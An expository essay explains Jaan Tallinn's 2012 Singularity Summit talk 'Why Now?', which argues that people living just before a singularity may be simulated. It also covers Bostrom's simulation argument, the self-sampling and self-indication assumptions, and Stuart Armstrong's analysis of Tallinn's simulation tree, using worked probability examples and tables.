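# Jaan Tallinn's "Why Now?": are people who live just before the singularity probably simulated?

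## The puzzle and the ideas available before 2012

"Why Now?" is an argument about why people find themselves alive in the early twenty-first century. It is an example of anthropic reasoning, the branch of philosophy and probability theory that studies what people can infer from being particular observers at a particular place and time. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped create the file-sharing service Kazaa and the calling service Skype, presented it in 2012 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence. His tentative answer was that many observers who seem to live in this period live in computer simulations of it.

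The singularity is the point at which self-improving machines create superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, and transform the world. Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, assumed that this transition would be fast. Computers now develop only as quickly as humans can think and communicate, but once a computer can design better computers, development no longer depends on humans and continues until it reaches the limits of physics. The programmers of that first computer may determine how everything turns out afterwards.

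### The coincidence

If the singularity is going to happen soon, people alive today occupy a strange position. Tallinn estimated, very conservatively in his view, that the era after the singularity would last a trillion trillion times as long as the era before it. A moment picked at random from the whole span would then have about a 1 in 10^24 chance of falling before the singularity.

Tallinn compared this to a lottery story he had heard from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should suspect that they have misunderstood the rules. The reasoning is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a person gives some rival picture of the universe only one chance in a billion, but a position like ours would come up one time in a hundred if that picture were true. Multiplying the two gives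 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-11, compared with about 10^-24 for the ordinary picture, so the rival is ten trillion times more likely after the update.

The size of the coincidence depends heavily on the pool from which a person is drawn. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far and about 8 billion are alive now, so a random draw from past and present humans picks a living person about one time in twelve, which needs no special explanation. The odds become extreme if the pool also includes a vast population after the singularity, or if the draw must pick one of the few people who might shape the event. Tallinn used both ideas. The hero of his talk, Fred, is a programmer who learns that his own work may decide the fate of the universe. If ten thousand people in all of history have such a role, a random human has a one in ten million chance of being one of them.

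### Slow lanes

Anthropic reasoning starts from the familiar problem that the way we gather evidence can limit what we find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins *Anthropic Bias* (2002), his general theory of the subject, with the example of a fishing net. If the net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of a hundred longer fish is no evidence about the smaller ones. Sometimes the observer's own existence limits the evidence in the same way. Intelligent life arose on Earth, but this is poor evidence that it arises easily, because any observer must come from a planet where it did arise.

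Tallinn borrowed an example about traffic. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had reported that Canadian drivers tend to think the next lane is moving faster, and attributed this to illusions. For instance, a car that overtakes you stays in view much longer than one you have passed. Bostrom (2000), in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*, replied that the drivers are mostly right. Cars bunch together at low speed and spread out at high speed, so slow lanes hold more of them. If a stretch of road has 60 cars in the slow lane and 30 in the fast one, two out of three drivers are in the slow lane, and a driver with no other information should expect to be one of them.

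The time people spend in a lane matters as well as the number of people in it, since a slow journey lasts longer. Bostrom therefore came to prefer a version of the reasoning that counts observer-moments, which are short slices of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. Tallinn made the same point by describing a life as a photo album in which pictures taken in slow lanes outnumber the rest. On that view, people should expect their experiences to be of the common kind.

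The driver knows which lanes are crowded and uses that to infer where she probably is. Fred's problem is different because he already knows that he lives in the years just before a singularity. He wants to infer whether those years contain more observers than they seem to, which means comparing hypotheses about how many observers exist. The theory has two rules for making that comparison, and they disagree.

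### Two rules for counting observers

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you treat yourself as a random draw from the observers in a chosen reference class within each possible world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. Bostrom introduced SIA as a supplement to SSA. Carlsmith, in his Oxford thesis *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), treats SIA as a standalone rule, which is simpler and gives the same probabilities.

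Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one observer, and on tails it creates nine, each in an identical closed room. You wake in such a room, knowing all this. What is the probability of tails?

With SSA, the probability of tails is 1/2. Everyone in either world wakes in a room like yours, so your experience was certain however the coin landed, and the probability doesn't change. With SIA, the probability of tails is 9/10, because heads has weight 1/2 × 1 and tails has weight 1/2 × 9, a ratio of one to nine.

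We can add a step that Bostrom uses in a similar thought experiment about bearded men in dark rooms. The rooms are numbered, room 1 exists on either outcome, and you discover that you are in room 1. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be there, but if it landed tails, a random occupant had a one in nine chance. A follower of SSA therefore lowers the probability of tails from 1/2 to 1/10. A follower of SIA makes the same adjustment but starts at 9/10 and ends at 1/2.

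This second step resembles the situation of someone who lives early in what may be a very long history. If the reference class includes all humans, past and future, then under SSA an early position is evidence against a large future population. This is the Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie and others had developed before Tallinn's talk. It could also remove the coincidence, since our position is not early if few people will come after us. Under SIA, the extra weight on populous worlds exactly offsets the penalty for being early in them, and the Doomsday argument fails. Tallinn named neither rule in his talk, so his listeners could not tell how much of his surprise depended on the choice between them.

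SSA also requires a decision about who belongs in the reference class. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a coin toss creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, and ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. A follower of SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11. A follower of SSA gives the same answer if chimpanzees belong in the class, but 1/2 if they do not, and SSA does not specify whether they do. The narrowest choice is the minimal reference class, whose size is N and which contains only observers whose experience is indistinguishable from yours. SSA with this class has a serious defect. Because every member shares your evidence by definition, learning that your kind of experience is common in one world and rare in another never changes the probabilities you give them, provided it occurs at least once in each.

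SIA avoids the choice of class, but it favors hypotheses on which more people exist. If heads creates one person and tails creates a million, someone who accepts SIA gives heads a probability of about one in a million before anyone has looked at the coin. In cosmology, the same reasoning would make a philosopher almost certain, without making any observations, that whichever of two theories predicts more people is true. Bostrom counted this against SIA. Carlsmith thinks the problems with SSA are worse and is inclined to accept the result, though he adds that SIA also leads to near-certainty that the universe is infinite, in which case counting people no longer works.

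### The simulation argument

Tallinn also needed a source of additional observers, which Bostrom had supplied in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom assumes that a computer that reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail would have conscious experiences. He then asks how many such minds a technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilization could run.

Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that an ancestor simulation, meaning the entire mental history of humankind, would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His own inputs, 100 billion people living 50 years each, give a total about ten times higher.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. At the corrected upper figure, one such machine could simulate all of human history in about fifteen millionths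 of a second. Even if the estimates were wrong by several more orders of magnitude, mature civilizations could still run enormous numbers of these simulations.

Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost all civilizations at our level die out or stall before they reach maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

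The formula behind this is short. Let p be the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, A the average number of ancestor simulations that each mature civilization runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilization before maturity. (Bostrom writes N where A stands here; the change keeps it apart from the size of the minimal reference class.) An average civilization then contributes H unsimulated people and pAH simulated ones, so the simulated share of all human-type experience is

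f = pAH / (pAH + H) = pA / (pA + 1).

If p = 0.01 and A = 1,000, one civilization in a hundred matures and runs a thousand simulated histories. Counting the hundred original histories, the simulated share is 1,000 out of 1,100, or about 91%. With a million simulations per mature civilization, it rises to 99.99%. The share falls below one half only when pA is less than 1, which for A = 1,000 means that fewer than one civilization in a thousand matures. A lack of interest in running simulations lowers the share just as early extinction does, because A is an average over all mature civilizations, including those that run none.

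Bostrom used what he called a bland indifference principle to get from the share of simulated people to a probability about oneself. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He compared this to a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects and is carried by a fraction x of the population. Anyone who hasn't been tested should put their chance of carrying it at x. This premise is weaker than the one the Doomsday argument requires, because someone using that argument treats herself as a random human even though she knows which century she lives in.

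Cancelling H assumes that civilizations which run simulations have, on average, about as many early inhabitants as those which do not. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki pointed out in 2011 that they might have far fewer. Carlsmith gives the example of one civilization that has ten early inhabitants and runs a thousand simulations of them, and another that has a billion early inhabitants and runs none. The formula gives a simulated share of 500/501, but the true share is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed repairs, and the three-way conclusion does not depend on this exact formula, but the example shows why treating all histories as interchangeable can lead to error.

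In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three options; he did not claim that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) still gives the third option a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number.

### Which part of history?

Bostrom's argument applies to only part of the "why now" coincidence. Ancestor simulations cover the time before technological maturity, and Bostrom wrote that simulators might end a simulation as it neared that stage, because simulating a posthuman civilization would take a great deal of computing power. Such simulations therefore add people who live before a singularity and few or none who live after it. If there were enough of these people to rival the whole posthuman population in number, it would no longer be surprising to find oneself before the singularity.

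Finding oneself *just* before the singularity could still be surprising. H includes everyone from the earliest humans to the last generation, and a complete simulation reproduces all of them in the original proportions. Let s be the share of these people in the final generations. Unsimulated histories contribute sH such people and simulated ones contribute s × pAH, so their share of the total is s(H + pAH) / (H + pAH), which equals s. If 8% of people in an original history live in its final generations, then 8% of people across all histories do too, regardless of how many simulations there are.

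Simulators would have to run the late periods more often than the early ones to change this. In the example of the hundred civilizations with their 1,100 full histories, the one mature civilization might also run 100,000 short simulations of only the final generations. If each contains 8% as many people as a full history, together they hold as many people as 8,000 full histories. The final generations would then account for about 89% of everyone, up from 8%.

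Bostrom considered whether simulators might simulate some people more than others, but not whether they might favor some periods. In his 2003 paper, he mentions simulations of a single mind and calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of these as ancestor simulations before most simulated people were in them. In the FAQ he adds that simulators might be especially interested in outstanding figures, which would give a very prominent person an extra reason to suspect a simulation, though he calls the epistemology of such reasoning "murky". Tallinn needed a comparable reason for simulators to concentrate on the years before a singularity. He suggested that superintelligences might search for one another using a simulation tree, a set of simulated histories that share their early stages and branch later.

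## Tallinn's talk of October 2012, step by step

The 2012 Singularity Summit took place at the Nob Hill Masonic Center in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October, the dates given in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012). The organizers' program, in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, lists the talk under its full title, *Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics*. Tallinn thought his half hour was too short for so many abstract ideas, so he worked with a young Estonian artist and presented the argument as a cartoon in nine episodes.

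The story begins with Fred watching a television report about a new data center. A mathematics professor predicts that computers will absorb matter and energy until the whole universe consists of computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. This future could be wonderful for humans or could kill them, depending on programmers like Fred. He sets out to find the professor and debug the theory, using empiricism, logic, and enough skepticism to keep considering alternatives. The people he meets while hitchhiking supply the premises of the argument one at a time.

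Tallinn opens the talk with the lottery story, with its odds of one in 10^60, to explain what the premises are for. He was looking for different rules, meaning a picture of the universe in which Fred's position is ordinary.

### People as algorithms, and their copies

A pool player in a pub explains the billiard-ball model of atoms, which the English scientist John Dalton proposed about two hundred years ago. Anyone who knows where the balls are and how fast they are moving can calculate where they will end up. Large objects are made of atoms, so the same holds for them, and simpler rules often suffice because most of the atomic movements cancel out. Brains are much more complicated than planets or billiard balls, but Tallinn thought individual atoms were unlikely to affect what a person thinks. A coarser description should therefore capture the step-by-step procedure, or algorithm, by which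 a brain turns signals from the senses into signals to the muscles. He concluded that people are the algorithms their brains carry out, and that they would probably feel no different running on other hardware.

Quantum mechanics is the obvious difficulty, since it makes some events unpredictable. Tallinn replied that quantum effects add only pure randomness, which a programmer can include in a model, and that nobody has yet found a physical process that a computer could not model in principle. This is a reasonable case that the world is computable, but it doesn't show that the world is deterministic, and his later advice on how to act relies on determinism. It also doesn't show that a computer reproducing a brain's behavior would have the brain's experiences, which Tallinn assumed, as Bostrom had.

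Next, Fred accepts a free bed at a sleep laboratory on condition that he stays two nights. On the second morning, a scientist tells him that a machine copied him and his room during the first night and merged the copies during the second. Fred searches his memory of the day in between and finds nothing unusual. Tallinn concluded that "Am I in the left room or the right one?" is an absurd question, because Fred was in both. If the universe contained many identical Earths, it would be just as absurd to ask which one we are looking at.

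Bostrom considers the same kind of question meaningful and answers it with a probability. The disagreement makes little difference to the counting. If nine out of ten copies of a person live in simulations, Bostrom would have that person be 90% confident of being simulated, while Tallinn would say that nine tenths of the person's copies are. Tallinn explained his view in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Asked how likely it was that we live in a simulation, he answered "50/50". He added that the question becomes less dramatic for someone who thinks of themselves as a group spread over the universe, because the answer is then only a fraction.

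### A universe that repeats

The third premise comes from another hitchhiker, a cosmologist. Patterns in the cosmic background radiation, the oldest light that telescopes can detect, suggest that the universe is very large and perhaps infinite. The part we can observe, which Tallinn called the Hubble volume, would then be one small cell of it. Its physical characteristics also seem finely tuned for stars, planets and life. Either some process set them that way, or the universe is so large and varied that it contains cells of every kind. Tallinn inferred from the second explanation that everything we experience happens in many places.

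A universe could be enormous and never repeat itself. Repetition also requires that a region of a given size can take only a finite number of distinguishable forms, and that conditions vary enough from place to place for those forms to recur. Cosmologists have reasons to accept both, but they are further assumptions.

Tallinn then imagined collecting every human experience, past, present and future, and sorting them by kind into the lanes of a highway. As with the slow lanes on a real road, you should expect to find your own experiences where the traffic is heaviest. He noticed that an infinite universe could weaken this argument, because every lane might then contain infinitely many experiences. You could pair the experiences in one lane one-to-one with those in the next, so in that sense all lanes would be equally full.

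He replied with the empirical observation that people experience losing the lottery far more often than winning it. An infinite universe contains infinitely many winners and infinitely many losers, who could also be paired off, yet nobody should expect to win half the time. So either the universe is finite or frequency matters even in an infinite one.

The reply shows that pairing is the wrong way to form expectations, but not how to measure frequency. Suppose one ticket in ten wins and there are infinitely many players. If you list them by repeating nine losers and then a winner, the share of winners settles at 10%. If you list the same players by alternating losers and winners, which is possible because there are infinitely many of both, it settles at 50%. Real lotteries have a natural order for counting, because we can count the players in one region and then in larger and larger regions.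 Tallinn needed a similar order to compare physical experiences with simulated ones across the universe, and he didn't provide one.

### From simulations to simulations of the singularity

A waiter hands Fred the simulation argument as a set menu from which he must choose at least one of Bostrom's three options. Tallinn thought it unlikely that practically all civilizations die out before they can run detailed simulations, and called this view "overly pessimistic". A vast universe makes it nearly certain that some civilizations survive, but that does not settle the point, because Bostrom's argument depends on the fraction that do.

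He also rejected the idea that our descendants will be able to simulate history but lose all interest in doing so. He said the trend was the opposite, citing a detailed simulation of the universe that scientists at Harvard had just released and the world's third fastest supercomputer, which was being set up for similar work. This is weak evidence about simulated people, since those programs model matter and galaxies rather than people. A civilization could remain fascinated by cosmology and still forbid simulations of conscious beings. Tallinn's stronger reason is that in a computable universe, even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to make some predictions or plans.

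With two options set aside, simulated experiences have to go on the highway along with physical ones. Simulations of complete histories would not concentrate experiences in the years just before a singularity, so Tallinn spent his last episode describing simulators who would run those years more often than others.

### Why superintelligences might simulate one another

The episode takes place in a cell of the universe where the singularity happened long ago. Tallinn admitted that nobody can know what a superintelligence would think about, but suggested that it might want to find others and communicate with them. Physical contact would be difficult because light seems slow to a mind that thinks very fast, and travel wastes energy. Signals can never reach the most distant parts of the universe.

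His solution assumes that everything is computable, so a distant superintelligence is the product of a natural computation, carried out by atoms instead of a machine. Communicating with it means interacting with that computation and examining the results. Another superintelligence could therefore run the same computation locally and talk to the copy. If two superintelligences each interacted with an accurate simulation of the other, Tallinn said, this could be indistinguishable from communication between the physical originals.

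The article *Acausal Trade* describes a closely related idea, in which agents cooperate without any contact because each can predict what the other will do. Each must first infer that a suitable partner probably exists. In the pandemic interview on Manifold, Tallinn said that some superintelligences, for example, may have goals that require a lot of matter, while others may need a lot of time. They could gain by trading if they are in parts of the universe poorly suited to their goals. He also said he believed that we are alone in our Hubble volume. If so, a superintelligence that arose here would have no neighbors close enough to signal.

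A real exchange requires each side to simulate the other, having chosen it from an immense number of possible minds. An accurate copy of the partner must also include whatever the partner is simulating, which may be a copy of the first superintelligence running another simulation. Tallinn did not discuss this regress. His argument about where people find themselves can hold despite these problems, because a superintelligence might learn a lot from simulating others even if none of them simulated it in return. The argument only requires such searches to be common.

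The argument also works only if the search passes through human history. A superintelligence that invented minds directly and talked to those would not learn which minds actually arise elsewhere. In *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a May 2026 episode of Hsu's podcast, Tallinn said that simulating other mature civilizations means modeling how they came about. This makes the twenty-first century "very attractive" to simulate.

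### The simulation tree

A superintelligence that doesn't know which minds exist has to try many possibilities and keep the most interesting. Tallinn assumed that it would have vast but limited computing resources, so it would avoid computing anything twice. If several possible superintelligences share a past, it would simulate that past only once. Programmers call this a tree search. The simulator runs one history until a superintelligence appears in it, goes back one step, makes a small change and runs forward again. Later it goes back two steps, then three. Tallinn compared this to making a video, then redrawing the last frame, then the last two.

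Suppose, for example, that a history has four stages, numbered 0 to 3, and the simulator tries two versions of every stage after the first. The first complete history takes four stage-runs, where a stage-run is one computation of one stage. The simulator then goes back one step and recomputes stage 3, which takes one more. Next it goes back two steps and computes a new stage 2, followed by two versions of stage 3, which takes three more. It now has four endings for eight stage-runs. Repeating all this from a different stage 1 takes another seven, for a total of eight endings and fifteen stage-runs. Stage 0 has run once, stage 1 twice, stage 2 four times and stage 3 eight times.

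Tallinn's general result, which he stated without numbers, is that the number of simulated moments rises exponentially as the singularity approaches. A longer tree with stages 0 to 10 illustrates this, again with two continuations at every step, if all stages last equally long and contain equally many people. Stage k then runs 2^k times, and the whole tree takes 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 stage-runs. The table compares this with 1,024 separate histories, which reach the same number of endings.

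| Stage | Runs in the tree | Share of the tree | Runs in separate histories | Share of separate histories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 1,024 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 256 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 9.1% |
| 9 | 512 | 25.0% | 1,024 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50.0% | 1,024 | 9.1% |
| All eleven stages | 2,047 | 100% | 11,264 | 100% |

Half of everyone in the tree lives in the last stage, and 87.5% live in the last three. These shares depend on how much the tree branches. The last stage would hold about two thirds of the people if every step had three continuations, but only about 14% if the average were 1.1.

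If there is also one physical history, which runs each stage once, then stage 0 has one simulated run and one physical run, and the odds that a person there is simulated are 1:1. The odds rise to 32:1 at stage 5 and 1,024:1 at stage 10. If the simulated histories were separate, the odds would be 1,024:1 at every stage. Sharing the early stages therefore makes people in late stages more likely to be simulated than people in early ones, but it does this by removing simulated people from the early stages. If the number of endings stays the same, sharing adds nobody to the last stage.

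The tree does use fewer stage-runs per ending, about two compared with eleven for separate histories. A simulator limited to 2,047 stage-runs could complete 186 separate histories, and the odds of being simulated would be 186:1 at every stage. If it used the same number of stage-runs on a tree, the odds would be higher than that from stage 8 onward and lower before.

This explains why someone living before the singularity might expect to be close to it. Fred's original coincidence also involved the era after the singularity, which Tallinn had put at a trillion trillion times the length of everything before. If both eras hold equally many people at any moment, each physical history that reaches a singularity would have to lead to about 10^24 times its own early period in simulated time to match that. A two-way tree with 87 equal stages would be large enough, since 2^87 stage-runs, each lasting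 one eighty-seventh of the early period, add up to about 1.8 × 10^24 early periods. But Tallinn did not estimate how large the search would be or how much of its resources a superintelligence would devote to it.

### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims about the tree:

- Most simulated moments fall late in history.
- People who live late in history are probably simulated.
- Living late in history is evidence that simulators use a tree.

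Tallinn asserted that in this type of simulation most simulated moments are late, which follows from the branching alone. But it doesn't follow that late people are probably simulated. If only one physical civilization in a million ran the eleven-stage tree, there would be 1,024 simulated final stages and a million physical ones, so only about one late person in a thousand would live in a simulation. By contrast, if there are enough separate histories, late people are probably simulated, even though most simulated moments are not late.

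Tallinn relied on Bostrom for the probability of being simulated. He said that anyone who expects the universe to produce a great many simulations indistinguishable from reality should bet on living in one. His claim applies only if such simulations are common, and the tree is one reason they might be.

Tallinn concluded that, *given* this model of the world, Fred should no longer be surprised to find himself where he is. He never said outright that our position is evidence for the tree, but the lottery story invites that inference, because a winner who suspects the rules is treating the win as evidence about them. The announcement for a repeat of the talk in London that December, Meetup's *Singularity Saturday, with Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, promised a model in which the singularity is "the norm, not the exception" for human observers. But a hypothesis can make an observation unsurprising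 without gaining support from it over its rivals, and Stuart Armstrong later asked whether the tree gains any. In San Francisco, Tallinn called everything he had said "just a hypothesis" and expected more convincing ones to follow. He suggested looking for ways people might be spread out in time as well as in space.

### How to act in a possible simulation

Tallinn did not want his listeners to treat the world as if it didn't exist, and he gave two reasons for behaving as though it were physical. One is that actions inside a simulation still have consequences. Anyone who runs a simulation cares about the results, so the people in it can influence the simulators' world. In the tree search, the result is a new superintelligence that the simulator may want to communicate with, so a simulated Fred would help decide what kind of mind the simulator meets.

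The other reason came from Michael Vassar, whom Tallinn thanked for guidance. A man who believes he is Napoleon may know that most people who believe this are in mental institutions. He should still act as the real Napoleon would, because if he is Napoleon, his actions matter a great deal. Similarly, some copies of each of us live in the physical universe, where their decisions have cosmic consequences and nobody is supervising. At the end of the eleven-stage example, there is only one physical person for every 1,024 simulated ones, but that person may affect an era a trillion trillion times as long as all earlier history.

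Tallinn added that in a deterministic world our physical copies must do whatever we do. A decision then settles what all the copies do, including the physical ones, so it is more than a gamble on being the one person who matters. This requires an exact physical copy to exist. A vast universe that repeats itself provides one, because each branch of the tree also happens physically somewhere in it. The tree alone doesn't, since its branches differ by design and most of them may depart from the simulator's own past.

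Copies that start out identical could still make different choices if quantum randomness affects their brains. Then a person's character and reasoning would determine only how likely the physical copies are to choose well. Influencing that likelihood would still be a reason to take the decision seriously, given how much depends on it.

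## Stuart Armstrong's analysis with the self-indication assumption, 2012

About a month after the talk, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analyzed the simulation tree in a post on the forum LessWrong. The post, *SIA, conditional probability and Jaan Tallinn's simulation tree*, is dated 12 November (GreaterWrong, 2012). Armstrong admired the talk and wanted to know whether the self-indication assumption (SIA) supports the idea that we live in the last stage of a tree. He considered SIA by far the most sensible rule for anyone who uses anthropic probabilities.

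He began by separating two questions. The first is where in a simulation tree people are likely to be if they know only that they live somewhere in it. Under SIA, they are probably in the last stage, because most simulated people are there. The second is whether another stage will follow ours before the singularity, given that we can see how far our own civilization has come.

The two-way tree with stages 0 to 10 shows the difference. Half of its people live in stage 10, so someone who doesn't know the date should give even odds to being there. Suppose this person then learns that it is stage 10 and wonders whether the tree ends there or continues to stage 11. Stage 10 runs 1,024 times in either case, so both trees contain the same number of people in this person's position, and counting them cannot show which tree is real.

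### Only people who could be you

Armstrong argued that SIA, despite its reputation for predicting large populations, does so only indirectly. It makes a large minimal reference class more probable. This class consists of the N observers whose experience you cannot tell apart from your own. The total population matters only if it correlates with N. It often does, because the more humans there are, the more likely it is that one of them is you, and the more intelligent species there are, the more likely it is that humans are among them.

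He gave an example in which the connection doesn't hold. You know you evolved on a planet but don't know whether it has rings. You have worked out that life on ringed planets arises independently of life on planets without rings. Since you could be on either kind, SIA raises the probability that life is common on both. Then you see rings. SIA still raises the probability that life is common on ringed planets, but your estimate for planets without rings goes back to what it was before you applied SIA.

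Armstrong used no numbers here, but a simple example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each kind of planet supports either one civilization or nine, with equal and independent chances, and all civilizations are the same size. Before you look up, SIA gives a 70% probability that ringed planets support nine civilizations, and the same probability for planets without rings. After you see the rings, the probability rises to 90% for ringed planets and falls to 50% for planets without rings.

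Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, makes a similar point about a philosopher who feels certain that the more populous of two possible universes is real. If each universe would contain exactly one such philosopher, SIA gives no reason for this confidence, just as it gave none to the occupant of room 1. The extra population counts only if it includes more philosophers in the same position. Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, was still correcting this misunderstanding nine years after the talk. He thought that puzzles about duplicated people had misled readers.

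People in the later stages of a simulation tree are like life on planets without rings once you have seen that your own planet has them. We could not be any of those people, so under SIA their existence makes a hypothesis neither more nor less likely. The same applies to everyone who lives after the singularity. Tallinn got his odds of 1 in 10^24 by comparing our era with that enormous later one, but under SIA the comparison has no effect as long as the number of people in our position stays the same.

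### The formula and the cancellation

Let P be the probability of something before any anthropic adjustment, P_SIA the probability afterwards, and X any other feature of the world, such as the number of stages still to come. Armstrong's formula is

P_SIA(N = n, X = x) = n × P(N = n, X = x) / E(N).

The factor n is the weight that SIA gives each world. E(N) is the average of N under the original probabilities, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the coin that creates one observer or nine, E(N) is 5.

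Now suppose you learn the value of N. The probability of X is then

P_SIA(X = x | N = n) = P_SIA(N = n, X = x) ÷ P_SIA(N = n)

= (n × P(N = n, X = x) / E(N)) ÷ (n × P(N = n) / E(N))

= P(N = n, X = x) ÷ P(N = n)

= P(X = x | N = n).

The second line applies the formula to the numerator and denominator. n and E(N) then cancel, leaving the ordinary probability in the last line. For someone who knows how many observers share their position, SIA changes nothing else.

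Learning about something unrelated to N does not have this effect. If X is independent of N, the factor n remains:

P_SIA(N = n | X = x) = n × P(N = n | X = x) / E(N).

All of this requires E(N) to be finite. GreaterWrong lists a companion post by Armstrong from the same day, *SIA fears (expected) infinity*. E(N) can be infinite even if every hypothesis contains a finite number of people. For example, suppose hypothesis k has probability 1/2^k and contains 2^k observers like you, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the average, so E(N) is infinite and the formula fails. Tallinn's talk allowed for an infinite universe, but Armstrong's results apply only to finite versions of the story.

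### A population in three steps

Armstrong illustrated the cancellation with a toy model of a population in the past, present and future. The past population is 3. At each of the next two steps, the population rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, with equal probability. This gives nine possible series, each with an original probability of 1/9.

You live in the present, so the model uses the present population as N, which averages 3. The probability of a series with a present population of 4 therefore rises from 1/9 to 4 × 1/9 ÷ 3 = 4/27.

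| Present population | Possible future populations | Probability of each series under SIA |
|---:|---|---:|
| 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 4/27 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3/27 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2/27 |

If you know only the past population, you should expect the present population to be above trend. The probability that it is 4 rises from 1/3 to 12/27, or about 44%. The expected future population also rises, from 3 to about 3.2, because a larger present population tends to lead to a larger future one.

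If you know that the past and future populations are both 3, SIA still raises your estimate of the present population. The probabilities that it is 4, 3 or 2 are now 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Armstrong called this a poor man's Doomsday argument because it makes a decline from the present to the future more likely.

But if you know that the present population is 4, the three remaining series have equal weights, so futures of 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 1/3, as they would without SIA.

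We know roughly how many humans are alive in our own world, but we don't know N, because it also includes any copies of our world that simulators may be running. So we may still be able to use SIA to learn something about the future.

### Five possible worlds

Armstrong compared five worlds to find out what SIA implies about the tree. He put eight civilizations at our stage in W1. The other numbers below are reconstructed to fit his descriptions, with two continuations at each step of a tree.

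- W1 is Tallinn's tree with us in the last stage. Its stages contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 civilizations.
- W2 is the same tree with one more stage after ours, which contains 16 civilizations.
- W3 has the shape of W2, with one stage still to come, but the same total as W1. Its stages also contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 civilizations, but we are among the 4. The tree has branched once less before our time.
- W4 is linear, meaning that its histories do not branch. It has 8 civilizations at each of four stages, so as many at our stage as W1.
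- W5 is linear and has the same total as W1. Fifteen civilizations over four stages make an average of 3.75 per stage.

A linear world could consist of complete simulated histories, or of physical ones. The table gives each world's probability under SIA, first from equal priors and then from priors proportional to 1/total. Neither the percentages nor the numbers used to calculate them come from Armstrong.

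| World | At our stage | Total | SIA, equal priors | SIA, priors proportional to 1/total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| W1 | 8 | 15 | 25.2% | 34.2% |
| W2 | 8 | 31 | 25.2% | 16.6% |
| W3 | 4 | 15 | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| W4 | 8 | 32 | 25.2% | 16.0% |
| W5 | 3.75 | 15 | 11.8% | 16.0% |

SIA lowers the probability of W3 and W5 because they contain fewer people in our position. It does not change the relative probabilities of W1, W2 and W4. Armstrong concluded that anyone who thinks W1 is more likely than W2 or W4 must be relying on a prior.

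SIA favors worlds with simulations over worlds without them. A world with one physical history and no simulations has only one civilization at our stage, so if it and W1 had equal priors, W1 would be eight times as likely. But W4, which has no tree, would have the same advantage, and so would W2, in which we are not in the last stage.

### What the prior has to do

Armstrong noticed that W2 and W4 have much larger total populations than W1, and thought it reasonable to count this against them. He suggested a prior in which larger totals are less likely and the total is independent of the type of world. This prior lowers the probability of W2 and W4, and SIA lowers that of W3 and W5, leaving W1 the most probable.

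Tallinn's assumption that simulators have limited computing resources could justify something similar. Suppose every simulator has enough computing power for exactly fifteen stage-runs. Only W1, W3 and W5 then remain, and with equal priors, W1 is about twice as probable as each of the others under SIA, with a probability of 8 / (8 + 4 + 3.75), or about 51%. The number of stage-runs doesn't have to be known, as long as it has a finite average and doesn't depend on the type of world, because the average multiplies every type's N by the same factor.

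A fixed budget also makes the answers to Armstrong's two questions agree. In a four-stage tree with fifteen stage-runs, our stage could contain 8, 4, 2 or 1 civilizations, depending on how many stages are still to come. With equal priors, SIA gives these possibilities probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. These are also the stages' shares of the tree's population, so we would probably be in the last stage after all.

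This result requires that a superintelligence with more history still to simulate runs our period fewer times. If it runs our period just as often and uses extra computing power for what follows, we are comparing W1 with W2, and SIA favors neither. Equal priors are also questionable, since people have other evidence about how far away the singularity is.

Priors proportional to 1/total give W1 a probability of about 34%, up from 20% if all five worlds were equally likely. A prior that fell more steeply would raise this figure, but never above 51%, because W3 and W5 have the same total as W1, and a prior that depends only on the total gives all three the same prior probability.

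Equal priors with SSA give the same 34%, if the reference class contains everyone in the histories. SSA multiplies each world's prior by the chance that a random member of the class is at our stage, which is N divided by the total. SIA with the 1/total prior gives the same product, because the prior already divides by the total and SIA then multiplies by N.

Tallinn's slow-lane reasoning resembles SSA, and under it our late position does give the tree some support. But SSA favors W1 over W2 because W2 contains more people who live after us, and the same reasoning leads to the Doomsday argument's prediction of an early end for humanity. It would be inconsistent to accept this reasoning for the tree and reject it for the human population.

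### Simulators with narrower interests

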